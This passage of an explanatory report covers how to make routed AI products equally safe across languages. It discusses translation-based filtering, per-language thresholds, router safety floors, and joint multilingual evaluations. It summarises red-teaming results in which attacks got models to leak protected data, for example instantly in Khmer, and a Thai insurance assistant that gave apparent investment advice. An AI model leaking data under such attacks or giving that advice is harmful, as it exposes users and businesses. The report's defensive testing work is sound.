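The larger model, with 70 billion parameters, gave unsafe answers in six lower-resource languages 9.1% of the time after English-only training and 0.8% of the time after training in all 12 languages. In Slovenian, the rates were 19.8% and 1.5%. The multilingual training set was 12 times as large, so the amount of data may explain some of the difference.

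The 8-billion-parameter model showed the opposite pattern. Its unsafe response rate in the same six languages was 3.3% after English-only training and 6.0% after training in all 12. But English-only training also made the model answer in the wrong language much more often. The share of answers in the right language fell by nearly 40% in German, Czech, Slovak and Slovenian, so a Slovenian speaker might get a refusal she couldn't read.

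Translation is a cheap way to get more training examples, but Lemofouet and colleagues describe a study in which carelessly translated data reduced performance. In non-English tests, a model trained on 386,000 examples in nine languages beat models trained on translated English data.

Azime and colleagues built AfriGuard from corrected machine translations. A language model wrote scenarios for each country, and three people from that country checked them before translation. This produced about 950 to 980 training requests per language. Training on AfriGuard raised the F1 score of a small model, Tiny Aya Earth, from 75.5 to 86.8 for telling safe requests from unsafe ones in African languages. The model also gave more proper refusals and fewer garbled answers. But the same training made AfriqueQwen3.5 4B worse at sorting requests by type of harm, so the effect depends on the model.

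Developers may be able to train a model for safety in several languages without writing example answers. *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (2026) describes training that uses only the questions from XSafety (28,000 in ten languages) and no answers from outside the model. Someone still has to translate and check the questions.

### Translating a request only to check it

An operator who can't retrain a filter that works unevenly across languages can translate requests into English before checking them. If a user writes in Swahili, for example, the product translates the request and runs an English filter on the translation. It uses the translation only for this check, so the model still receives the original request and answers in Swahili.

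Lemofouet and colleagues report a study in which translating text into English before filtering it worked better than multilingual classifiers for most low-resource languages. That is plausible, because English filters have far more training examples. But the filter checks only the translation, so it can miss harmful meaning that the translation loses. If a Bengali question about hot-wiring a car were translated as one about warming it up, the reverse of the mistake in MultiJail, the filter would approve it and the model would receive the original question. Slang, insults and euphemisms are especially likely to lose their meaning in translation.

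Running a multilingual filter on the original as well could catch some of these cases. Suppose one filter catches 60% of harmful requests and the other catches 80%. If they fail independently and the product acts when either flags a request, together they catch

1 − 0.40 × 0.20 = 92%

False alarms add up too. If the filters wrongly flag 5% and 4% of harmless requests, the pair flags about 8.8%.

Translation takes time, but the user may not notice if the product runs the check while the model prepares its answer:

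extra wait = max(0, translation time + filter time − time until the model's first word)

If translating a user's message takes 300 milliseconds, filtering it takes 50 and the model needs 500 to begin answering, running the check alongside the model adds no wait. Finishing the check before calling the model adds 350 milliseconds. Checking the model's answers this way is slower, because a translator often needs the whole sentence. In Hindi, for example, the main verb usually comes at the end, so the product would have to hold back each sentence until it had checked it.

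An outside translation service also receives everything the user writes, and may be in another country. The operator can avoid this by running an open translation model on its own servers, if a good one exists for the language. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* used EuroLLM-9B, which covers all 12 of the study's languages, to translate tasks into English and the answers back. This improved the small model's writing in lower-resource languages but did little for the large model's. The study didn't test whether translation improved safety checks.

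### One filter with a threshold for each language

Putting the same filter on every route addresses uneven filtering and limits the damage from differences in safety between models. The filter should sit outside the routing rules, so that an operator who adds a rule for Swahili can't accidentally leave it out.

Using the same threshold everywhere would still protect some languages better than others. Du and colleagues' decision models, for example, needed separate thresholds to reach the same accuracy in each language. For a filter on answers, the operator can start from the highest unsafe response rate it will accept, t. If H(g) is the rate for language group g before filtering, then

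share of harmful answers to catch = 1 − t / H(g)

In the invented product described earlier, the rate of harmful answers before filtering was 2.6% in English and 16.8% in Swahili. To bring both rates down to 1%, the filter must catch about 62% of harmful answers in English and 94% in Swahili. If it caught 90% in both, the rates would fall to 0.26% and 1.68%, and Swahili speakers would still get harmful answers more than six times as often as English speakers.

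To set the filter's threshold for a language, the operator has native speakers label a sample of answers in that language as harmful or harmless. The operator then picks the highest threshold at which the filter catches the required share of harmful answers, and checks how many harmless ones it blocks. If catching 94% of harmful answers in Swahili means blocking a fifth of harmless ones, the operator needs a better filter or a safer model.

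A better filter can be small. Azime and colleagues trained one with 270 million parameters that performed about as well on African languages as models up to 30 times its size. They tested it on new scenarios from the dataset it was trained on, so it may do worse on real messages.

Setting thresholds by language also depends on identifying the language correctly. For a message that mixes Swahili and English, the cautious choice is the stricter of the two languages' thresholds. People who mix languages will then have more harmless requests refused, unless the operator sends flagged requests to a safer model instead.

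### A safety floor for the router

A router can narrow the between-model gap by excluding models that haven't passed a safety test in the user's language. Model m may serve language g only if

U(m,g) ≤ t

U(m,g) is the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for model m's unsafe response rate in language g. A model that nobody has tested in Swahili has an upper limit of 100%, so it fails. The router can still choose among the passing models by cost or quality. Like any minimum standard, the floor also needs a matching limit on over-refusal.

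When the language is uncertain, the router can compare how each model does in its worst likely language and pick the model that does best. Suppose a two-word message could be English or Swahili. If model A's upper limits are 2% and 4%, and model B's are 8% and 20%, the router compares 4% with 20% and picks A. Someone who disguises a request's language would then tend to reach the safer model. The rule doesn't help when the language identification tool is confident but wrong.

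The cost depends on the limit and on how many people use each language. Suppose model A costs 1 cent per request and model B costs 0.2 cents. Model A gets 90% of English requests and 20% of Swahili requests, and 5% of all requests are in Swahili.

| Limit on unsafe responses | Models allowed in English | Models allowed in Swahili | Cost per Swahili request | Change in total bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
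| None | A and B | A and B | 0.36 cents | – |
| 10% | A and B | A | 1.00 cent | about +4% |
| 5% | A | A | 1.00 cent | about +12% |

With a 10% limit, each Swahili request costs nearly three times as much, but the total bill barely changes because so few requests are in Swahili. An operator whose users mostly write in Swahili would face a much larger increase. Answers may also take longer if A is the larger model.

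Switching models affects language quality more in some cases than in others. In the AfriGuard tests, Gemma 4 31B wrote African languages about as well as the smaller adapted model and was safer, so users would lose little by switching to it. Thai speakers would get much less fluent answers if they were moved from Typhoon to Llama 3.

When no model passes, the operator could use the safest one with a strict filter and tell users about its limits or, as a last resort, stop offering the language. Even a model that passes may fail on new kinds of harm, as Bhatti and Vaddina's results for English showed, so the floor needs new tests as well as repeated ones.

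### Testing the assembled product

Testing can reveal all three sources of unevenness and supplies the rates that thresholds and safety floors depend on, but it doesn't narrow a gap by itself. Public institutes have begun to share the testing. Their International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, formerly the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, has ten members, including Kenya, Japan and the European Union, according to Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI, 2026).

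In the network's second joint exercise, Vij and colleagues tested two models with 699 requests covering privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaks. The institutes produced more than 6,000 translated requests, and people who knew each language reviewed the answers. Jailbreak protection was weakest. In Japanese, Korean and Swahili, at least one of the models gave acceptable responses only about half the time. On privacy, both models did worse in English than in their best other language, one by about 8 percentage points and the other by about 14.

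Local reviewers also found problems with the questions that even an accurate translation would not fix. Canadian reviewers of the Cantonese answers pointed out that a question about copying T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* no longer tested for copyright violation in Canada, because the poem's copyright had expired there.

The third exercise tested AI agents, which use tools to carry out tasks. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, gave two models 156 tasks in each of nine languages. The tasks covered fraud and leaks of sensitive information. The larger model passed 33% to 57% of them, depending on the language, and the smaller one passed 14% to 35%. English was safer overall for the larger model but not for the smaller one.

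These rates count both unsafe behavior and incompetence, because an agent could also fail by not completing a harmless task. In English, agents did not complete about 30% of harmless tasks. One AI judge disagreed with human reviewers on 15% to 36% of tasks, and the other on 23% to 41%. Disagreement was generally highest in Telugu, Hindi and Swahili.

#### Singapore's red-teaming challenges

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) has tested more of the languages spoken in Asia. In its 2024 challenge, people tested four models for bias, and nearly 70% of the incidents were in regional languages, according to Campaign Asia's *Nearly 70% of bias incidents in AI LLMs occur in regional languages*. That share also depends on how many attempts people made in each language, so it isn't a failure rate.

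The 2026 challenge tested whether simulated apps would leak protected data. More than 80 people from 14 countries attacked the same seven apps in English and in a regional language (IMDA, *Challenge Report*, 2026). IMDA gave each country one of two models, Gemma 3 27B or its adaptation SEA-LION v4, based on which languages the models officially supported. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded.

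| Weakness that the attack used | English | Regional languages |
|---|---|---|
| Failure to recognise intent across languages | 48.2% | 58.9% |
| Sensitivity to how text splits into tokens | 21.6% | 52.5% |
| Social and cultural framing | 37.6% | 26.3% |
| Misleading context | 46.3% | 47.3% |

Regional versions did much worse on one type of attack and better on another. The averages combine 14 countries and two models, so they can't separate the effect of the language from the effect of the model. They do show that choosing a model for its official language support isn't enough to protect the app.

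Weaknesses also differed between regional languages. Vietnamese participants solved the easy challenges within 30 minutes, but the same approach worked less well on apps in other languages, such as Malay. An early summary, IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026), describes one participant who needed more than an hour and 58 techniques to get data from an app in English, but succeeded immediately in Khmer. We can't infer the typical difference from this single case.

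Singapore also helps companies test real products. The case study *Jingjai* describes an assistant that answers questions about insurance and benefits from employees of a Thai bank group. Testers used Thai, English, a mixture of the two, and Thai in Latin letters. GovInsider's *Tricking GenAI chatbot with sweet talk* (2026) reports that when testers asked in Thai about shares, the assistant named specific securities in a way that could be taken as investment advice. A general test of dangerous requests could easily have missed this.

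For a product that routes requests to different models, testers would send the same requests in each language through every route and record the model, the filter decisions and the final answer. Native speakers would write some of the requests and review the answers without knowing which model wrote them. If the Swahili answers were worse, the records would show whether to retrain the model, adjust the filter or change the routing rule.

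### Evidence from routed systems and single models

Miao and colleagues and others who tried safety training across languages tested it on single models. The results for translating text before checking it and for language-specific thresholds come from classifiers tested on their own. The network's joint exercises also tested each model separately.

Bhatti and Vaddina tested a router that chose models by their predicted risk, but mainly in English and without a pass mark for each language. The costs and benefits of a safety floor given here are calculated, not measured. Singapore's 2026 challenge came closer to testing a product that routes by language, since a fixed rule assigned a model to each country, but it measured data leaks rather than harmful answers. The test of the Thai assistant covered a complete product, though GovInsider's account doesn't mention a router.
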